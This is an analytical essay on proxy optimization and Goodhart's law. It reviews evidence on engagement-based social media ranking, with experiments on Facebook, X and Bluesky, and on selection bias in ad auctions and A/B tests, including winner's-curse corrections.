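Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how Facebook built the first version of its scoring system in just over a month. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also used experiments, in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write. In the final scale, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a comment of at least five different words earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for the relationship between the two people, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

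The survey covered the people who give and receive feedback, but not the much larger number who would see a post because others had commented on it. Many respondents also cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare counted for at least five times as much as a like.

The change worked for the company at first. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2018 tests it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Metz quotes an internal research note from November 2019 that also credits MSI with higher revenue. The two accounts conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the note lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose.

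The benefit varied by country and did not last. By April 2018 Facebook had found that reliance on MSI was reducing its daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer helped increase visits. This looks like a stalled goal, in this case the company's own, but nobody has published the curve, and much else about Facebook changed that year.

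Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had become worse. According to one internal memo, users did find posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, as the designers had hoped. Hagey and Horwitz judge that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed that gain.

The posts also changed. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was spreading widely while posts on self-care and animals struggled. One post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Facebook's researchers looked into it and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers. A Polish political party told Facebook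 that the new ranking had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The analysis of clicks is better evidence than either complaint, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party had its own conduct to excuse.

This is adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and an ordinary A/B test would probably have missed it. Such a test changes the ranking for only a small share of users, and publishers have little reason to change what they write until the new ranking reaches most of their audience.

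Facebook revised its ranking formula several times. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that an emoji reaction had been worth five points since 2017, compared with one for a like. The company cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, around October 2020, to zero. After the change to zero, according to Nieman Lab (2021), users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. In that case, the angry reaction had been raising the scores of posts without increasing user activity.

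The Cato Institute objected that Facebook had never singled out anger. All the reactions other than the like had the same weight, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but a ranking compares individual posts, and a post that draws mostly angry reactions benefits from their weight however rare they are elsewhere. Removing that weight may still have only a modest effect. If every reaction to the article in the table is angry, a weight of zero lowers its score from 1.14 to 0.94, which is still higher than the photo's score because most of the article's score comes from comments.

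Facebook's data scientists were more concerned about reshares. One component of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. Early tests showed that lowering this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. An employee proposed extending the change to other posts and wrote that Zuckerberg would not do so "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant that Facebook was judging a correction to its proxy, MSI, partly by the correction's effect on MSI.

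*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how the company later went further and demoted news and political posts as a category. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes an internal presentation that warned against this approach. Most users wanted as much civic content as they already saw, or more, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. The topic of a post was also a poor proxy, and suppressing civic content reduced use of Facebook.

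### Feeds against users' own judgement

Reports on the leaked documents give no figures for how dissatisfied users were, but Milli and colleagues measured something similar on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based feed would have shown each person and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see others like it.

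The table gives the difference between the engagement-based and the chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that a platform would want them to come back.

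If the goal is to show people what they say they want, the ranking did slightly better than the chronological baseline overall but worse on political tweets. Twitter had found in internal experiments that the same ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so a clear gain on the proxy came with a very small gain on the goal. The result for political tweets is the most serious of the three outcomes that people attribute to Goodhart's law. The baseline is itself affected by optimization, because earlier recommendations influence whom people follow and both feeds contain tweets by users who have learned what the ranking rewards. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

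The researchers then tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the user wanted to see more like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference thus improved users' satisfaction partly by showing them less criticism of their own side, which some would count as a loss to the public. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

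Keeping half of a pool of twenty tweets is very weak optimization, about 0.7 nats, and engagement ranking had already selected half of that pool. A platform that ranked thousands of posts by predicted survey answers would optimize this new proxy much more strongly. That might surface more civil posts from the other side, or it might expose flaws in the survey that such a small pool cannot reveal.

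*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares people's feeds with what they consider important in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to move from the Following feed, which shows posts from those accounts, into the ranked For You feed.

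People followed accounts that roughly shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302 (1 would mean the same order of priorities and −1 the reverse). The correlation between users' values and the values that the ranking promoted was −0.150. This second figure measures only how the ranking selected among posts from followed accounts, so the finished feed may still have matched users' values to some extent, since the posts it drew from did. Users perceived a slight match.

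The mismatch was mainly among Democrats, for whom the correlation was −0.229, compared with −0.041 for Republicans. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was slightly above zero for Republicans and still clearly negative for Democrats. The average for all users is therefore a poor guide to any particular user.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that giving replies a high weight helps pull feeds away from users' values. The posts that people liked and reposted expressed values fairly close to their own, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats, which suggests that people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would supply about two-thirds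 of the total if every other action counted as much as a like. The real share is probably lower, because some of those other actions may count for more than a like.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people, and about 65 of those events (6.8%) were replies. They call for a causal test, and Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). In the same article, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the predicted reply had been the largest cause of "ragebait". X had since increased that prediction's weight fifteenfold for posts by friends, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. A deliberate change of weight is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but Bier gave no data.

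Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university article about the study, claims that as the algorithm gets better at reading behaviour, it drifts further from what users care about. The study cannot show this because it examined one ranking system over two months and did not compare a better predictor with a worse one. A better predictor might narrow the gap, for instance by distinguishing friendly replies from angry ones. The article also claims that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study suggest the opposite.

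### Experiments that change the ranking

Audits compare posts. To find out what a ranking does to people over weeks, researchers have to assign different rankings at random.

William Brady and colleagues compared three kinds of feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 users received an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed, which reduced the prominence of people who post very often and of posts likely to be toxic. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes it.

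Before the election, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed. After the election, it contained nearly 80% more. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 57.3%, for political posts after the election, so the increase was probably not the same for every kind of content. Participants kept their assigned feeds while the supply of posts and the mood of the network changed, so stronger optimization does not explain the jump. A gap measured in one month may therefore be much larger in the next, even if the ranking stays the same.

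Users of the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they judged its norms about toxic posts less accurately. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky less than users of the diversified feed did. Yet they did not post, like or share significantly more than the other groups. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or outraged posts, according to Kellogg Insight. A small minority accounts for most of that engagement, and it shaped what the ranking showed everyone. The ranking thus used the engagement of a few active users as a proxy for what many less active users wanted.

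Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. They left X's ranking in place, used a language model to identify posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved those posts up or down. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports a sample of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Within ten days, the change had shifted it by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

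*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last. The study used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers for up to six months around the same election. It assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

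Averaged over the five alternatives, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees. Polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so this would undo two and a half years of the increase. The two most effective alternatives, adding news and moving toxic posts down and constructive ones up, each reduced polarization by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

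Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from adding news and from challenging stereotypes, which both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed. Adding news was among the alternatives that reduced polarization most, but moving toxic posts down and constructive ones up reduced it by nearly as much without significantly worsening users' experience.

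X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users in the summer of 2023 to stay on one or the other for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

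Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected polarization. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The engagement score does not count this effect on the public's opinions. The change of opinion is not in itself a failure of the proxy, since nobody has shown that these users would reject it on reflection.

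The best-known null results come from studies that academics conducted with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. In separate experiments, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshares, reduced posts from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. According to a summary by Stray and colleagues, none of these changes detectably affected polarization or the other political attitudes measured. The chronological feed did change the political content people saw, and it reduced their use of the platforms. Similarly, UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that in a later experiment on live Facebook and Instagram feeds, most users rarely saw false content, and removing it did not measurably change their beliefs.

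### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked people how a tweet made them feel just after they read it. The Meta studies measured general political attitudes after weeks or months. A feed can make people angry every day without changing their view of the other party, which also depends on family, television and decades of habit. In all of the studies that measured content, engagement ranking or its removal changed what people saw. The results differ on whether this changed their attitudes.

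The interventions differ too. A chronological feed removes the ranking's boost to angry posts along with its other effects, good and bad, and these may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues argue that this makes such experiments attractive but diffuse, and that changing only the polarizing posts is a more direct test. Their result and that of Stray and colleagues fit this argument. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on polarization when they switched X users between ranked and chronological feeds, which suggests that the type of intervention matters more here than the platform.

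Small effects are also easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 17,000 people in each. Stray and colleagues could use fewer because they compared people's later answers with their earlier ones and pooled five treatments. But their result is barely statistically significant, and it was one of three significant results among ten planned outcomes, so it needs a replication.

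Gauthier and colleagues offer a different explanation for the null results from Meta. If a ranking changes whom people follow, its influence continues after someone turns it off, and an experiment that turns it off will find no effect. Their "off" experiment had about three times as many participants as their "on" experiment, so a shortage of data does not explain why the results differ. But the two groups had chosen different feeds beforehand. People who prefer a chronological feed may respond differently, and the design cannot fully separate this from a lasting effect of earlier exposure. If the effect does last, the harm at a given strength of optimization depends on a user's history as well as the current setting, and none of the laboratory curves include that history.

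Finally, each of these experiments changed the feeds of only some users and left the rest of the platform the same. Publishers and politicians kept writing for the usual ranking, and participants in the "off" groups kept reading what they wrote. The Polish party's shift to negative posts would reach the treated and untreated groups alike, so comparing the groups would not reveal its effect. A null result in such an experiment is good evidence that changing one person's ranking has little effect on that person's attitudes, but much weaker evidence about the effects of changing everyone's ranking.

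### Use and retention

The main argument for engagement ranking is that people use ranked feeds more. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, publishes and describes "Is Ranking Good?", a presentation a Facebook employee gave in May 2018. The employee called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". People liked ranked feeds better than chronological ones, and use dropped at once wherever Facebook disabled ranking.

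Independent experiments found effects in the same direction, with more engagement under algorithmic feeds. In the Meta studies, people used the platforms less with a chronological feed. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down on X. Switching the algorithmic feed off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, though this estimate was not quite statistically significant.

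These findings cover weeks or months, and retention over years is harder to establish. The longest record is Facebook's own, in which MSI raised the number of daily users during 2018 before its benefit faded. Platforms also choose between rankings by testing which ones keep users, as Milli and colleagues note, so one that quickly drove people away would be unlikely to stay in use. A seven-week test could still miss slow losses, as long experiments with advertising have shown. Even so, the evidence that engagement ranking helps platforms keep users is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that it changes political attitudes.

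Retention is also some evidence that users value a feed, since people who return to it for months presumably get something from it. Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets overall. But habit can also bring people back. The employee who defended ranking in 2018 also argued that it had changed the meaning of friendship on Facebook. In this account, a good ranking hides posts from friends who have little in common with a user, so people can add such friends without cluttering their feeds, and they then share fewer personal things with the larger group. Colleagues disputed this in the comments.

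A platform's ranking may not even maximize the time people spend there. If it did, no change to it would increase that time. The alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The measurements cover only desktop computers, and X may have had other aims, but the increase suggests that X's ranking was some way from maximizing active time.

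### Strength as a missing variable

Nearly all of this research compares a ranking with no ranking or with a single alternative. These comparisons can show that engagement ranking changes what people see and that, on Twitter, it did a poor job of selecting the political content users said they wanted. Whether the harm grows steadily as the ranking gets stronger, levels off, or begins at some threshold can't be determined from them.

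A few studies come closer to testing different strengths of optimization. Milli and colleagues repeated their analysis of the first ten tweets in each feed with every shorter length down to five. A shorter list is a stricter selection, and the results held. But halving the list adds at most about 0.7 nats of selection, too little to show how outcomes change as selection gets stricter. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts both up and down, which gives three levels of exposure to them if the normal feed counts as the middle one. But X optimized for engagement just as strongly throughout.

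Facebook has run more suitable experiments. An undated internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed to test three changes in countries at risk of violence: slowing down posts that were spreading quickly, demoting posts that had passed through two or more reshares, and removing downstream MSI for all content. Each change would still be either on or off, and would apply to about 1% of users for a month, with another 1% as a control group. Staff would measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and visits, so they would see the proxy and part of the public goal together.

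The most useful measurements would be those Facebook made before the 2018 launch, which it has not released. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests of the MSI scale on some of its users, "using various strengths of the scale". This is a dose-response design with a known proxy, although the tests came too early to capture how publishers responded. Outsiders could now run a similar test on Bluesky by randomly assigning users to feeds that mix engagement ranking and chronological order in different proportions, and asking them each week whether they were glad to have seen what they saw.

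## Ad auctions and product tests that select on noisy predictions

Most companies that rank posts earn their money from ads, which they choose by auction. The auction ranks ads partly by predicted click rate, and anyone with the logs can compare the predictions with the clicks that followed. When the goal is clicks, the proxy and the goal are both click rates, so the gap between them can be stated in percentage points.

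### How an auction picks an ad

When someone opens a page with room for an ad, the common pay-per-click auction goes through four steps:

1. Each advertiser submits a bid, the most it will pay for a click.
2. A model predicts how likely this person is to click on each ad.
3. The system multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate to get a ranking score, and shows the ad with the highest score.
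4. If the person clicks, the advertiser pays the lowest price that would still have won. This is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's predicted click rate.

Suppose ad A bids $2.00 and has a predicted click rate of 1.5%, while ad B bids $3.00 with a predicted rate of 0.8%. Their scores (bid times predicted click rate) are 3.0 and 2.4 cents, so A wins despite its lower bid and pays $1.60 per click. If A's true click rate is only 1.0%, the platform earns an average of 1.6 cents per showing. With an accurate prediction, B would have won and the platform would have earned 2.0 cents. Real auctions also adjust the score for ad quality, in Google's case partly to avoid losing users over the long run.

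Under this pricing rule, an inflated prediction lowers the winner's price per click, which hurts the platform and the losing advertiser. Under other arrangements, inflated predictions can hurt different parties. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes companies that buy ad space on behalf of many advertisers. Such a company picks the most promising ads from its own pool, then bids for space in an outside auction based on their predicted value. If the predictions are too high, it bids too much and may overcharge its clients.

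### Why the winner's click rate disappoints

Predictions that are correct on average for every ad will still be too high on average for the ad that wins the auction. In an example from Fan and colleagues, two ads each have a true click rate of 50%, and a model predicts either 60% or 40% for each, with equal probability. At least one prediction is 60% three times out of four, so the winner's average prediction is 55%. With ten such ads, it would be almost 60%. The winner's true click rate would still be 50%, so the overestimate would grow from 5 points to almost 10. Fan and colleagues call this maximization bias.

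Real ads differ in quality, so an auction can select better ones. Suppose that all bids are equal, and that true click rates and prediction errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and the regressional slope is one half, so on average half of any predicted advantage is real. The table gives the winner's average advantage over a typical ad, in percentage points.

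| Competing ads | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted advantage | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| True advantage | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Gap | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

As in best-of-n, going from 10 options to 1,000 doubles both the winner's true advantage and the gap between its predicted and true click rates. If a typical ad has a click rate of 1%, the winner's true rate rises from 1.22% to 1.46%, while the model's overestimate of that rate grows from 18% to 31%. The larger auction is still better for anyone who wants clicks. The overestimate causes trouble only when someone uses the prediction to set a price or a budget.

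*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on A/B tests, distinguishes two errors that also arise in ad auctions. The first is the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value, and the second is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. In the auction with 1,000 ads, the best ad has a true advantage of 0.65 points. The winner's prediction is 0.46 points above its own true advantage, but only 0.27 points above the best ad's. The auction's actual loss is the 0.19-point difference in true advantage between the ad it chose and the best one.

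More accurate predictions reduce this loss. If the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.1 points, the winner's true advantage in the auction with 1,000 ads rises from 0.46 to 0.58 points, and the gap shrinks to 0.14.

Noise does more harm when its size varies between ads. Suppose an established ad has a well-measured click rate of 1.3%, and a new ad has a predicted rate of 1.4% with the large errors assumed above. The best estimate for the new ad is 1.2%, but ranking by the raw predictions puts it first. Fan and colleagues note that models train only on ads that won earlier auctions, so the full pool contains many ads of kinds that are rare in the training data.

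### Correcting ad predictions

Fan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls every prediction towards the average by multiplying its distance from the average by a factor λ. To estimate λ, developers train the same model twice with different random seeds and measure how much the two versions disagree about the same ads. They divide the variance from this disagreement by the variance of predictions across ads, then subtract the result from one. λ estimates the share of the variation in predictions that reflects real differences, so it would be about one half in the example with equal variances. The correction applies to the log-odds of a click, which keeps the resulting probabilities between 0 and 100%.

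Shrinking every prediction by the same factor does not change the ranking, so the correction improves bids and forecasts but cannot recover the loss from choosing the wrong ad. An alternative from reinforcement learning uses one model to choose and another to predict, but it doubles the computation needed for each auction, whereas training twice adds none.

Fan and colleagues tested the method offline on 15 million records from a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. They removed test records more often when a separate model predicted a high click rate for them, to imitate a pool of candidates weaker than past winners. They repeated the experiment 40 times. The table shows how much predicted clicks exceeded actual clicks. Platt scaling is a standard recalibration method that fits the predictions to a labelled sample.

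| Method | Top 2% of ads | Top 10% of ads |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Platt scaling | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| λ correction | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| Platt scaling and λ correction | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The λ correction removed nearly all of the overestimate, though its results varied more from run to run than those of Platt scaling.

The uncorrected error did not grow with stricter selection, although the normal model predicts that it would. However, the two errors, 3.2% and 3.9%, are hard to tell apart, given their standard errors of 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. The test also covers a narrow range, since moving from the top 10% to the top 2% should increase the gap in log-odds by only about 38%. In addition, the error is measured as a percentage of actual clicks, which are more common among the top 2%, so it can stay flat even as the gap in percentage points grows. The experiment confirms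 that selection inflates predictions, but it is weak evidence about how fast the inflation grows as selection gets stricter.

### Winners among product tests

Companies select product changes in much the same way, running an A/B test of each one and launching it if its estimated effect on some metric is high enough. The estimate is a proxy for the true effect, which is the company's goal. Because companies select changes with high estimates, the estimates for the changes they launch tend to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

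Suppose a company launches every change whose estimated effect is more than two standard errors above zero. The table shows the results for changes of different true sizes, with effects measured in standard errors.

| True effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of launch | 2% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| Average estimate if launched | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

A weak change, unlike a strong one, needs a lucky estimate to pass. A stricter threshold makes the overestimate worse. If the company requires an estimate of at least three standard errors, a change with a true effect of one standard error has an average estimate of 3.4 standard errors when it passes. But the stricter threshold also screens out more of the useless changes, so the average launched change is better.

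The inflation adds up when a company totals the effects of everything it launched in a year. For a test with true effect a, standard error σ and launch threshold c, the expected overstatement is

σ · φ((c − a)/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The formula already allows for the chance that the change never launches, so summing it over all tests gives the expected error in the total. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this total at the rental company Airbnb. As *MUSE* (2025) summarizes their work, adding up only the significant results can inflate the overall estimate, and they proposed estimators that remove the bias. The true effects are unknown, so such a correction has to substitute estimates for them.

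*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), published by Amazon, describes how many companies divide resources among product groups according to the measured effects of the features each group launched. The winner's curse inflates these measurements and so distorts the division. A group that runs small, noisy tests may appear to have achieved more than one that made the same real improvements and measured them precisely.

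The statistician Andrew Gelman recommended a multilevel model in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner's curse”*, his response to a post about Airbnb's method. Such a model uses many experiments to estimate how large true effects usually are, then pulls each experiment's estimate towards that range. A simple version shrinks all equally noisy estimates by the same proportion. This works well if true effects are normally distributed, but it shrinks the estimate too much for the occasional real breakthrough.

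Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a version at Meta that shrinks large estimates less. It multiplies each estimate by v/(v + σ²), where v is found by adding the squared estimate to the typical variance of true effects and dividing by four. If that variance and σ² are both 1, the simple method halves every estimate, turning 3 into 1.5 and 10 into 5. The new method turns 3 into 2.1 and 10 into 9.6.

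Mudd and colleagues tested the new method on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The original estimates differed from the repeat results by an average of 0.128 percentage points. Simple shrinkage reduced the difference to 0.112 points, and the new method reduced it to 0.101, 21% less than the original difference. The repeats were also noisy, so even a perfect estimate of the true effect would not have matched them exactly. Mudd and colleagues did not report how the error changed with the launch threshold. In their simulations, the bias grew as the estimates became noisier, but the production data do not show how bias varied with noise.

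### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Even an exact estimate may be of the wrong metric. Companies often care about an outcome that takes months to appear, such as whether users keep returning, but have to decide within weeks, so they use a faster metric as a proxy. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed at Google for choosing that proxy based on the company's past A/B tests.

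They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + N/V)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, N is the variance of the test's noise, and V is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests. A good proxy must correlate with the outcome and have effects large enough to detect above the noise. Larger tests have less noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

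Suppose weekly visits have r = 0.8 and noise eight times as large as the variation in their true effects, while clicks have r = 0.4 and noise half as large as the variation in theirs. Clicks are the better proxy, with a quality of 0.33 against 0.27 for visits. If the test includes 16 times as many users, the quality of visits rises to 0.65 and that of clicks only to 0.39.

Estimating r takes care because both metrics come from the same users. If chance puts more enthusiastic people in the treatment group, clicks and long-term use will both look better, whatever the change does. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. In an artificial example, they set the correlation between true effects at 0.2 and the correlation between noise at 0.7, and gave the noise twice the variance of the true effects.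 The measured effects would then have a correlation of 0.53. Their method separates true effects from noise by modelling both together across many tests.

They applied it to 307 tests of a recommendation system, each with about 1 million to 100 million users. The proxy that agreed best with the long-term outcome showed a significant effect in only 6% of tests, and its quality was 0.17. Another proxy agreed less well with the outcome but showed a significant effect in 37% of tests, and its quality was 0.26. A weighted combination of three proxies, with weights that varied with the size of the test, reached 0.30.

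Even the best of these proxies is weak. If effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero, which Tripuraneni and colleagues found roughly true of their data, a quality of 0.30 means the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The mistakes may do less harm than this suggests, since they are most likely when the true effect is small. But if a company launches many changes based on such a proxy, much of the reported progress will probably not appear in the long-term outcome.

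The method also assumes that the next test will resemble past ones. If engineers start designing changes to raise the chosen metric, r may fall, and they will not see this in the historical record until the long-term results arrive. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit a population of tests that changes quickly. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) combines the proxy with the slower outcome, which the industry calls the north star. The best weights depend on the proxy's quality and the size of the experiment, so tests large enough to measure the outcome directly need not rely on the proxy alone.

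### Sales that would have happened anyway

An advertiser usually wants an ad to cause sales, not just clicks. The number of purchases by people who clicked is a proxy for the number of sales the ad caused. Suppose 1,000 people click an ad at a total cost of $500, and 50 of them each buy something that earns the advertiser $20. The ad appears to have made a $500 profit. But if 45 of the 50 would have bought anyway, the ad brought in only $100 and lost $400. Marketers call the sales an ad causes incremental, and measuring them reliably takes an experiment that withholds the ad from some people.

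Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran such experiments at eBay. The company stopped buying the ads that MSN showed to people searching for eBay's name, and total clicks from MSN to eBay were 5.6% lower afterwards, according to the paper's supplement. This figure includes seasonal changes, so the researchers used clicks from Google, where eBay kept advertising, as a control. They concluded that these ads had no measurable short-term benefit, because most people who clicked them were already trying to reach eBay.

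Ads on other search terms did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the spending went on frequent customers, whose purchases the ads did not change, so the average return was negative. The true returns on search advertising were a fraction of what conventional, non-experimental methods had estimated. Those methods overestimated the returns because people who intend to buy are also more likely to click.

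This is a causal failure, and stronger optimization could make it worse. Imagine that 20% of frequent customers buy after seeing an ad and 19.5% buy without it, while for new customers the figures are 2% and 1%. A system that targets likely buyers will choose the frequent customers, who are ten times as likely to buy after seeing the ad. A system that maximized incremental sales would choose the new customers, because the ad raises their chance of buying by twice as many percentage points. The better the first system becomes at predicting purchases, the more of the budget it may spend on people who would have bought anyway.

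The correction for maximization bias would not help here, because the mistake is crediting frequent customers' purchases to the ad. The correction relies on disagreement between two versions of a model, and both versions would correctly predict that these customers buy a lot.

The eBay experiments compared ads with no ads, so they do not show how incremental sales change as targeting becomes more precise. eBay was also already well known, and its results for new customers suggest that ads might benefit a less familiar company more. The short-term measurements could have missed slower effects on customers' habits. Still, the experiments show that a proxy can remain accurate about purchases while being badly wrong about what the advertiser gains.

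### Scam advertisers in the auction

Fraudulent advertisers can also exploit an auction. They may bid high because each victim is worth a lot to them, and their deceptive ads may attract many clicks. In articles from November and December 2025, Reuters published internal documents on how Meta handled such advertisers. The articles appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

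In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. A separate document estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta's ad system tries to match ads to people's interests, so someone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more of them. The click raised the system's prediction that the person would click again, whether or not they were being cheated.

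Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found a lower figure, but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems predicted at least a 95% chance of fraud. If those predictions were well calibrated, nine out of ten advertisers with a 90% score were fraudulent, but all ten could keep advertising. A lower threshold would stop more fraud but also exclude more honest businesses. Through "penalty bids", Meta made suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win an auction.

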